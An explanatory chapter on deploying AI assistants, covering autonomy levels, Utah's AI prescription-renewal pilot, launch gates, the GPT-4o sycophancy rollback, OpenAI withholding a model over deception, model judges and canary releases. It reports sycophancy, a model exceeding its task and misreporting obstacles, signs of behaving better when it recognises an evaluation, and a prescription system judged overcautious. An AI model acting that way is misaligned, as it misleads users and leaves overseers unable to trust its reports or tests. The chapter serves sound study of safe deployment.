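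Errors can also come in clusters. An error rate of 1% could mean 50 wrong refunds every day, or a bug that makes every refund wrong on one day in a hundred. The average loss is £500 a day either way, but in the second case the bad day costs £50,000.

The failure rate of one in 10,000 is a guess, and it is hard to check. If a tool runs 1,000 times in testing without a failure, the test shows, with 95% confidence, only that its true failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, the recall tool's expected loss would be £9,000 a day instead of £300. The failures that matter most here are very rare, so testing for them takes a great many runs.

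A hard limit should therefore replace the formula when a single error could ruin the shop or seriously injure somebody, or when nobody can estimate the error rate well enough for the formula to be useful. The shop may still be able to keep the feature. For example, the payment system could reject any bulk refund above £20,000 unless two employees enter it themselves. The shop then knows the most it can lose in one run and can use the formula for anything below the limit.

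### Five levels of autonomy

Choosing a feature doesn't settle how much the assistant may do with it. The five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* described the role left to the user. For the shop, it is simpler to describe what happens to one refund request:

| Level | What the assistant does | What the clerk does |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Says that the customer seems entitled to £30 | Decides, and makes the refund |
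| Draft | Fills in the refund form and writes the reply | Corrects both and submits them |
| Act after approval | Prepares the payment and waits | Approves or rejects it |
| Act and report | Pays, and sends the clerk a report | Checks afterwards, and can cancel during the two-hour hold |
| Act alone | Pays, within fixed limits | Sees only totals and alarms |

The biggest change comes when the assistant no longer needs approval before it acts and only has to report what it did. If a clerk goes home early, a customer whose payment needs approval has to wait, but an assistant that only has to report sends the money anyway. The shop can then correct a mistaken payment only if somebody notices in time and the payment can be reversed.

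Each feature needs its own level of autonomy. The shop might let the assistant answer general questions alone, draft replies to complaints, and only suggest account closures. Choosing a level for refunds is harder. Approving 5,000 a day would exhaust the clerks, so the shop would probably require approval for some and reports for the rest. It would then have to decide which cases a person checks.

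### What a system can do and what it may do

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), all at ExxonMobil, argue in *Separating Capability from Permission* that installing a better model and letting it do more are separate decisions. They compare AI agents to employees, who may be able to do a job alone and still need a manager's approval.

The framework rates capability from C1, a model that can recognise patterns, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation. It rates permission from A1, where a person carries out the task and calls on the agent for small parts of it, to A5, where people only set policies. Reviewers first assess the capability, which sets the highest permission they can consider. They then lower the permission if needed until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the team has to redesign the product.

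Their main example is an agent that looks after a data platform for drilling sensors. Asked to "find and fix data gaps", it finds the missing data, reads the logs to work out the cause and starts a job to fill the gap. This puts it at C4, so it could in principle run at A4, with nobody supervising the individual steps. ExxonMobil runs it at A3 because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt the data that other systems use. At A3, a person watches the results, approves the consequential actions and can reverse them.

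A second ExxonMobil system helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It could run at A3, but the company limits it to giving advice, at A2. Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record, and engineers can't undo a sizing mistake once the equipment is down a well. So detection and reversibility, two of the criteria in the shop's ranking, largely determined the level in both cases.

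The shop should record the two ratings separately because models change much faster than the consequences of a mistake. A new model may choose the right refund more often, but it doesn't make a payment easier to recover. With separate ratings, nobody can raise the assistant's autonomy just by upgrading the model. The shop can also lower the permission after a bad week without arguing that the model has become less capable.

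The framework has some weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues call the platform agent's repairs reversible, but they also warn that a repair job can damage data silently, and people can reverse only damage they have noticed. Their A3 covers both agents that need approval for each action and agents that act first if their actions are reversible, and the shop needs to distinguish between the two. Capability probably should not set the upper limit on permission, either. People have let spam filters act alone for decades, despite their limited abilities, because each mistake is small. The paper presents the two systems as evidence that the framework manages risk effectively, but it reports no error rates or losses for either system and no comparison with a team that didn't use the framework.

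A permission level also has no effect unless software enforces it, as the PocketOS deletion showed. At the shop, "act after approval" has to mean that the payment system rejects any refund a clerk hasn't approved, however capable the assistant is.

### How much autonomy companies allow

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues give some idea of what companies do in practice. They surveyed 306 practitioners, kept the answers about 86 systems in production or in a pilot, and interviewed 20 teams. Of the deployed agents in the survey, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had set the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox, isolated so that mistakes can't reach live systems.

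Several teams started with features that could do little damage. One agent investigated technical faults and wrote reports for engineers, but could not change the live system. Other systems served only the company's employees at first, because mistakes mattered less and experts were close by. Employees were the main users of 52% of the surveyed systems. The shop could do the same by letting its clerks question the assistant for a few weeks before any customer does.

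The 68% figure comes from only 60 answers. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, and this sample was far from random. The researchers recruited people through a Berkeley summit on agents, an industry meetup, an online course and social media. For the interviews, they began with companies in their own professional network. Companies whose staff attend such events may be more ambitious than average, or better informed about the risks.

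The survey also can't show that short runs make agents succeed. It covers only systems that reached users, so it can't compare them with cautious projects that failed. Research prototypes in the wider survey ran for many more steps, which could mean that teams cut back before deployment or that the less cautious projects were never deployed. The number of steps is also a crude measure of risk, since an agent can read ten help pages without doing harm but can send money to a thief in one step.

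The survey closed in October 2025, and the best models the interviewed teams named were OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Models have improved a great deal since then, so agents may now run much longer between checks, but only a later survey with the same question could show whether they do. ExxonMobil's engineers, writing in 2026, still expected most real applications to stay between A1 and A3. The survey's researchers regard their results more as evidence of how teams think about deployment than as lasting percentages, which seems the right way to use them.

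### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions. Doctronic, the company behind it, already ran a medical chatbot and an online clinic. State and federal laws don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

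The rules appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a 12-month agreement that the parties signed in October 2025. The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of 192. It may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances (drugs with a risk of abuse). The patient proves their identity and photographs the bottle or label, and the system checks pharmacy records for a more recent prescription. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If something doesn't fit, it passes the case to a doctor. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any time.

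The pilot has three phases, which correspond closely to the upper levels of the shop's scale:

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review | Autonomy level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Act after approval |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | Act and report |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Act alone, with spot checks |

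The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but it sets no pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce's letter *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (April 2026) says the system must demonstrate "consistent safety" before it moves to the next phase, but doesn't say what level of agreement would count.

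Phase 1 also includes few patients for what it is meant to show. Even if doctors found no harmful renewals among 250 patients, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. Spread over 192 drugs, 250 patients would average little more than one per drug, so some drugs might reach Phase 2 without any reviewed cases. Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors would review 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would be much better evidence, but the agreement specifies 250 patients in total.

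### The first results

In May, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

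Out of 1,000 requests, that would mean 720 recommended renewals. The first doctor would not approve about 65 of them, and neither doctor would approve about 22. The 97% figure is inflated because the second doctor saw only the cases that the first hadn't approved, so a second opinion could only raise the score. If second doctors had also reviewed the approved renewals, they would probably have objected to some of them.

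The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, the sample was small, and the state has started an independent review. Yesil (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, which is that agreement with a doctor shows that the system followed the usual procedure, but not whether patients came to harm in the following months. The state has only early and limited evidence on patient harm. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers deliberately trying to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

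Doctors judged that the system was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it referred to them on clinical grounds. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might help many patients, but an unnecessary referral usually causes a delay, while wrongly renewing a blood thinner could cause a bleed that nobody can undo. Doctronic would have to prevent a great many delays to justify one such error.

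### The critics

In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board argued that every renewal requires clinical judgement, because a patient who keeps refilling without an assessment can stay on the wrong treatment for years. It also complained that the state had told it about the agreement only after the system was live. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported the board's call, and the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

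The state refused the next day, saying a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good answer for Phase 1, but it doesn't apply to the later phases, in which the medicine goes out before any doctor has looked at the case.

The central medical dispute is over how much patient information the system has. Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient has collected, but not recent blood tests, blood pressure or a new diagnosis of kidney disease. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) concedes that missing information matters most in treating chronic illness, which is what the pilot does. It still recommends that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their full medical record or see a clinician by video. One reason is that ordinary practice is often no better. Busy clinics approve renewals in batches with little review, and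 Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without asking the prescriber.

The memorandum also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. The estimate is relevant because refusing a renewal can also do harm. But Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes only about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription. That share includes people who can't afford the medicine, so faster renewals can help only some of the people in it.

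For the most dangerous drugs, the memorandum proposes hard limits. It would remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, along with the rest of its class. For certain blood thinners, any sign of bleeding would send the case to a doctor, and patients would need current laboratory results before a refill. It would also require a blood test for people on chlorthalidone, a diuretic. These proposals are hard to reconcile with the memorandum's statement that the list already left out drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about these drugs after the launch. If the state had consulted the boards beforehand, it might have had a safer list from the first day.

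Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in Phase 1. The state and the board had set up a joint working group, and Doctronic hoped to add new drugs once it had shown the system was safe. Pavelle mentioned injectable diabetes medicines, which the company had initially left out for safety reasons. Fierce Healthcare described Phase 2 as a check on 10% of cases, which would be much weaker than the full review in the agreement.

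Michelle Mello, a law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, considers most of the drugs low-risk but warns of scope creep, in which approval for one use of AI soon leads to many more. Utah has since approved another company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric medicines. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that there were also pilots with Nolla and August AI by October 2026. According to Yesil, these newer pilots extend to initial prescriptions for acne. Doctronic's agreement ruled out new prescriptions, and its results are poor evidence about them because a renewal begins with a diagnosis a clinician has already made.

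## Deciding whether a version is fit to launch

The Utah agreement listed what Doctronic had to measure but set no pass marks, so nobody could know in advance which results would stop the pilot from moving on. A launch gate needs both measures and pass marks. The shop reaches its most important gate when the assistant is ready to issue refunds. By then nearly everyone involved wants the assistant to pass, because the engineers have worked on it for months and the managers have told the directors when to expect it.

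### Setting the gate

The shop starts from its list of harms and asks what evidence would show that each one is rare enough. For the refund tool, the gate might look like this:

| Test | Pass mark | If the version fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 attempts to send money to another account or exceed the order's price | No successes | No launch |
| 2,000 past refund requests that clerks have already settled | At most 12 wrong payments | No launch |
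| 1,000 valid requests from past customers | At most 10 refusals | No launch |
| 1,000 replies compared with the audit log | No reply reports a refund that the tool didn't make | No launch |
| 500 replies marked for tone | No worse than the current version | The head of support may accept it in writing |

A slightly curt reply does little harm, and the team can adjust the prompt later, so tone doesn't need to block the launch.

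The shop has to write these figures down before anyone runs the tests. If it sets no limit and the assistant then refuses 14 valid requests out of 1,000, someone will point out that 14 isn't many, but they would probably have said the same about 20. If a pass mark turns out to be badly chosen, the shop can change it for the next version and record why.

Somebody also needs the power to stop a launch. At the shop, the heads of fraud and complaints can each do so, and neither reports to the manager who promised the launch date. Only the chief executive can overrule them, and must do so in writing. A missing test result counts as a failure, because otherwise a team short of time could pass by skipping the hardest test.

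Tests can give wrong results. OpenAI (2026) misconfigured its original runs of HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, on its model GPT-6 Astra, and corrected the published scores in September 2026, 19 days after launch. The shop can catch some such mistakes by first running each test on the current version, whose results it already knows.

### How strict a pass mark has to be

Suppose the shop can tolerate wrong payments in 1% of cases, or 20 errors in 2,000 requests. A pass mark of 20 errors would be too lenient, because a version with a true error rate of 1% would, by chance, make 20 or fewer errors more than half the time. So would some slightly worse versions. With a pass mark of 12, a version with a 1% error rate passes only about 4% of the time.

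Some good versions will also fail the stricter mark. A version that makes errors in 0.5% of cases, half the rate the shop can tolerate, would fail about one time in five. The shop can reduce both kinds of mistake by testing more cases, which takes more time and money.

Repeated attempts also weaken the gate. If the team makes ten trivial changes to a version with a 1% error rate and tests each result on a new set of 2,000 cases, the chance that at least one passes is about one in three. The shop should record every attempt and require a real explanation of what changed between attempts.

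### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

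OpenAI's launch process had several parts:

- Offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, which the company informally called "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but these mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (made-up information), but used the results more to track progress.
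- An A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users and recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how they used the product.

The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. No launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' vague unease and launched the version.

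The sycophancy probably came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Changes to memory and newer data may also have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. This was OpenAI's early assessment, a week after the launch, so the details may be wrong.

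If this explanation is right, the A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem, because it measured whether users were pleased and training had rewarded the model for pleasing them.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty version for around five days.

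OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account on May 2, OpenAI promised to change its launch approval process. It would add tests for sycophancy and formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It would also let volunteers try some versions early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

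Some of the missing tests took longer to add. In April 2025, OpenAI's research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of its launch process. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that October, included new benchmarks for emotional reliance.

The promise about qualitative evidence is the hardest to keep. Testers often feel that something is off, and a company that stopped every launch for this reason would release very little. At the shop, it might be enough to delay a launch by three days if two testers independently have doubts, while someone turns their complaint into a test. For GPT-4o, testers might have submitted the same bad business plan once as an enthusiastic user and once as a doubtful one, and checked whether the model's assessment changed.

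### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI called off a model launch over safety concerns that included deception. The company had released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that the October launch was off, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

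Citing the Journal, Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. That makes both faults more serious, because a user who leaves an agent alone for hours often depends on the agent's own report to learn what it did.

News outlets disagreed about what had happened to the model. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called it a delay, while Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the release. Hale's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (2026) described the release as pulled, but its summary predicted delays. "Scrapped" fits OpenAI's statement better, and later events support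 it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covered the safety of a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October, but the next Astra was GPT-6.2, released on November 17. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, compared it with GPT-6 Astra as the previous Astra release. There was also a delay in the sense that customers waited seven weeks from the announcement for a new Astra.

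It is less clear how GPT-6.2 Astra met the bar. OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the model's system card, the developer's report on its tests and risks. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The section "Blocker Deception" in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appears to deal with this kind of failure.

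GPT-6.2 Astra therefore launched with a regression in honesty about its own work, one of the areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. The new regression may well be much smaller, and failing to mention an obstacle is usually less serious than inventing a result. But an outsider would need to see the old standard and both models' scores on the same tests to know whether GPT-6.2 Astra met that standard or OpenAI changed it.

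A gate can also attach conditions to a launch instead of blocking it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the launch of GPT-6 Astra, the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. OpenAI released it with stronger protections. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the same level, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that its tighter safeguards also block some legitimate security research. OpenAI may have treated deception differently because it is harder to contain. A filter can block dangerous requests, but a model that misreports its work makes it harder to tell whether any other safeguard is working.

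If a team changes a model in the final days before launch, it has to rerun the blocking tests on the version that will launch. Despite GPT-6.2's impressive benchmark results, early testers complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops and declared tasks finished too soon. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI thought some of these testers had missed last-minute improvements.

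### The company as its own judge

The main objection to the GPT-6.1 decision is that OpenAI alone judged the model. It set the standard, decided that the model had not met it, and confirmed the decision only after a newspaper had reported it. A company could approve a launch just as privately, and it loses money every time it refuses one.

The refusal deserves some credit for that reason. OpenAI gave up a planned flagship release weeks before its date, and it is hard to see a commercial motive for admitting that the model was deceptive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes alignment evaluations by two outside organizations, the UK AI Security Institute and the safety lab Apollo Research, but testing a model does not in itself give them the power to stop its release.

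Mowshowitz also doubts the tests. He thought GPT-6 Astra was already "pretty misaligned", so he isn't reassured that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, got similar scores. That judgement is open to dispute, but OpenAI's own report found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its scores will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use. The gate has stopped a model from launching, but it may still let through others that it should stop.

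The shop has the same problem on a smaller scale and can deal with it more easily. It can pay an outside auditor to choose 200 of the test cases, keep them secret from the engineers and mark the results. The auditor only needs to know whether each customer should have got the money, not how the model works.

### Letting a model do the marking

Clerks can't read 500 replies after every small change to the assistant. Many teams therefore use model-graded evaluation, in which a second language model, the judge, marks each reply against written rules. Judges tend to give higher marks to longer answers and to answers from their own model, and their marks can change with the wording of the rules.

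Gupta and colleagues checked Nubank's automated judges against people before relying on them. For an agent that handles questions about undelivered bank cards, three analysts marked past conversations as a pass or a failure and explained why, and the majority view became the verdict. An automatic process then used their explanations to rewrite the judge's instructions, and the researchers tested the revised judge on conversations that the process hadn't used. In the four tests with published results, the judges matched the analysts' verdict 73% to 89% of the time.

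The checking was worth it. One judge, which assessed whether the agent had properly collected a delivery address, was right 69% of the time with its original 12 lines of instructions. Giving every conversation the same mark would have been right 78% of the time. Among other mistakes, the judge marked the agent down for not collecting an address when the customer didn't need a new card. Rewriting the instructions, which grew to about 80 lines, raised its accuracy to 89%. But the test had only 90 conversations, and the researchers kept 30% of them for the final check. The new judge therefore got about 24 out of 27 right, three more than if it had always given the same mark.

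Even a good judge can't measure rare failures. Suppose it catches 90% of bad replies and wrongly fails 10% of good ones. If 1% of the assistant's replies are bad, the judge fails 10.8% of them all. If the share of bad replies doubles to 2%, the judge fails 11.6%, an increase of only 0.8 percentage points. A judge is useful for comparing versions that differ a lot, but to check for wrong refunds, the shop should use code to compare each payment with the correct amount.

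The researchers also measured how far different judge models agreed with each other, using Cohen's kappa:

**κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

Correcting for chance agreement matters when most replies are fine. Two judges who each pass 95% of replies at random will agree 90.5% of the time. If two real judges with the same pass rate agree 93% of the time, their kappa is only about 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement.

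On one of Nubank's tests, the rewritten instructions raised agreement between two models, measured by kappa, from 0 to 0.745, and GPT-5 and o3 reached 0.95. This is good evidence that the new instructions were clearer, but weaker evidence that the marks were right, because models can make the same mistake. The paper describes the scores as stable across vendors, but all seven models it lists for this comparison are OpenAI's.

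### What Nubank found with real customers

Nubank then ran A/B tests of five agents and measured satisfaction with a net promoter score, based on ratings customers give right after a conversation. The score is the percentage of enthusiastic customers minus the percentage of unhappy ones, so it ranges from −100 to 100.

| Agent | Change in satisfaction score | Change in share of cases solved without staff | Gap to expert staff |
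|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
| Product explanations | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |

All figures are in percentage points. A team can raise an agent's satisfaction score by passing difficult customers to staff, so it is encouraging that the card delivery agent also solved far more cases itself.

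But much of the 37-point gain may have come from giving the agent useful tools, which almost any team would have done, with or without careful evaluation. The first version could only look up help articles and transfer customers to staff, while later versions could track a card and order a new one. The comparison with staff is also a little generous to the agent, since it hands over cases it can't solve, and those then count towards the staff's scores.

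Versions of the card delivery agent that failed less often in offline tests got higher satisfaction scores from customers. The two best versions cut the average failure rate by 20 to 25 points and had the largest gains in satisfaction. Another version hardly improved on either measure. Gupta and colleagues conclude that teams can rely on offline evaluation and run fewer expensive live tests.

This evidence is useful, but it covers only about eleven versions of one agent, and the text gives no correlation coefficient. The researchers also used the offline scores to drop unpromising versions, so nobody knows whether customers would have liked some of those. The relationship looks much weaker between agents. For debt management, offline failures fell by only 3.5 points while satisfaction rose by 40. For credit limits, two kinds of failure fell by about 15 and 11 points, but satisfaction rose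 by only 4.5. The comparison isn't fair because the agents had different tests and starting points, but it means the shop can't use results from its delivery questions to predict how customers will react to refunds.

Nubank and OpenAI also drew different lessons about small changes. Nubank's engineers fix one part of the prompt at a time and argue that they don't need to retest the whole prompt after each fix. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o each looked good alone but apparently caused trouble together. Nubank had a milder surprise when it moved an agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. The agent stopped looking up customers' details before answering because it had no explicit instruction to do so, and adding one solved the problem. For the shop, a quick test after each small fix seems reasonable, as long as the complete version goes through the whole gate before launch.

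### Harms that nobody measures

Even when offline scores reliably predict customer satisfaction, a version can do well on both and still cause a harm that neither measures. GPT-4o had good results in both offline evaluations and the A/B test, but neither detected its sycophancy.

Some harms even raise the satisfaction score. Suppose a new version of the shop's assistant tells annoyed customers that they are right and that their refund is on its way, when it has only passed the request to a clerk. The customers fill in the survey a minute later and give high marks. They learn that the refund wasn't on its way the following week, after the survey has closed. If the shop picks from ten versions by satisfaction score, it will tend to pick the one that misleads customers in this way most often.

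In other cases the survey doesn't reach the person who is harmed. If a reply contains another customer's address, the customer who receives it may not notice and may rate the conversation highly.

Many serious harms are also too rare to noticeably change an average. If the assistant discloses an address in one conversation out of 10,000, the shop will have 20 disclosures a day, but a test of 500 conversations would probably include none. Even if every affected customer gave the lowest possible mark, the average satisfaction score would hardly change.

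The shop has to go back to its list of harms and find a separate measure for each one, because more data of the same kind, such as more satisfaction surveys, would leave the same gap. To catch false promises, it can compare replies with the audit log. To catch leaked addresses, it can plant invented ones in the test database and search every reply for them. Some harms will still have no test, and the gate's paperwork should list them as untested so that the heads of fraud and complaints know what risks they are accepting when they approve the launch.

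## Releasing in steps and rolling back

A version that passes the launch gate can still fail with real customers, and the gate's paperwork already lists harms that no test covers. The shop therefore gives the new version to a few people first and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. For the assistant that pays refunds, the plan might look like this:

| Step | Conversations a day | Hold for | What stops the release |
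|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | 2,000 copies, no customers | A week | A proposed refund above the order's price, or more wrong refunds than the gate allowed |
| Staff use | About 300 | Three days | A serious fault that a second person can reproduce |
| 1% canary | 2,000 | Two days | Errors at twice the usual rate, or one leak of another customer's data |
| 5% canary | 10,000 | A week | A statistically significant rise in errors or complaints |
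| 25% of customers | 50,000 | A week | The same, or a queue that the clerks can't clear in a day |
| Everyone | 200,000 | Two weeks with the old version on standby | The same |

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a similar sequence for high-risk uses, with stopping criteria that the team sets beforehand. The paper focuses on medical software, but any software team under pressure to finish a release needs the same discipline.

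Each release step has to test the whole version. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) counts an agent's prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies as part of what a team releases. If someone edits the prompt during a canary release, the canary has to start again.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the shop copies customers' messages to the new version and stores its replies, while the current version answers the customers. The new version may look up orders, but it can only do dry runs of refunds. Otherwise a customer could get the money twice, once from each version.

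Shadow mode can expose faults that tests with invented cases miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment on upgrades to embodied agents, which act through a robot or simulated body. Isolated tests found 60% of the faults detected before activation, and shadow mode found the other 40%. The isolated tests missed every case of unstable retries, which appeared only under live timing. At the shop, a fault of this kind could make the assistant request the same refund repeatedly when the payment system is slow.

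Shadow mode works less well for long conversations, because the customer is replying to the old version. If the new version asks for a photograph of the kettle and the old one doesn't, the customer won't send one. The shop can compare single replies but can't see how the new version would have handled the rest of the conversation. Google also warns that copied traffic can affect the live system if both versions share stored data, and that shadow mode is often harder to set up than a canary.

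A team can do something similar with old conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When the real rate of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method had predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour where the researchers could compare the method with OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%.

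Its estimates of how often something would happen were rougher, generally within a factor of two to five. For one behaviour, which the researchers call calculator hacking, the method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, including its tools. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate on average. So replaying old conversations is a good way to discover new problems and see which problems are getting worse, but it is too imprecise for estimating how many wrong refunds the shop will pay.

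### Staff use

Employees test the product next. They ask about their own orders and try to get refunds they aren't owed. They can report problems that no metric covers, such as a reply that is correct but sounds like an accusation. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, starts each software release with its employees' traffic. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the release then reaches growing shares of customers, starting with non-paying ones.

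Staff are a poor sample of customers, though. They know how returns work, they write clearly, and there are few of them. The shop's 900 staff conversations could easily fail to reveal a fault that would affect hundreds of customers a day.

### The canary

During the canary, the shop compares customers on the new version with customers on the old one over the same hours. Comparing this week with last week would be misleading, because a sale or a postal strike could change the number of complaints by itself. Google recommends starting with a small group and the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, and adding subtler measures as the group grows. It suggests using perhaps a dozen measures at most. It also advises running one canary at a time, so that engineers know which change caused a problem.

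Metrics for the old and new versions have to be kept separate during a staged release. In Google's example, a faulty new version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic. The overall error rate is then 1%, which might be mistaken for an ordinary rise in errors.

Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* describes the canary as a check for acute faults that lasts from a few hours to a day. That is long enough to reveal a fivefold increase in crashes, but not a small decline in quality. Since monitoring tools can miss false answers, the shop's clerks should also read a sample of canary conversations every day, while software compares replies with the audit log.

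Software can also stop the release. *Deployment guardrails for updating models in production*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a tool that moves a small share of traffic to a new model, watches preset alarms for a "baking period" and returns to the old model if one goes off. Automatic rollback makes sense for anything the shop can count reliably. If a clerk merely finds the new replies odd, the release should pause while someone investigates.

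There is little evidence on how much canaries help. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* reports an estimate from the navigation app Waze that canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, but this covers only one company and ordinary software. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that there has been little formal study of canaries for models whose inputs keep changing. The case for using them with AI products rests mainly on the strong argument that they expose fewer people to a faulty release, and on experience with other software.

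### How many conversations are enough

Suppose the new version fails in a share *p* of conversations. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the rule of three:

**95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/n**

After one day of a canary release to 1% of traffic, the shop has 2,000 conversations. If none of them failed, the failure rate is probably below 0.15%, which could still mean up to 300 failures a day at full traffic.

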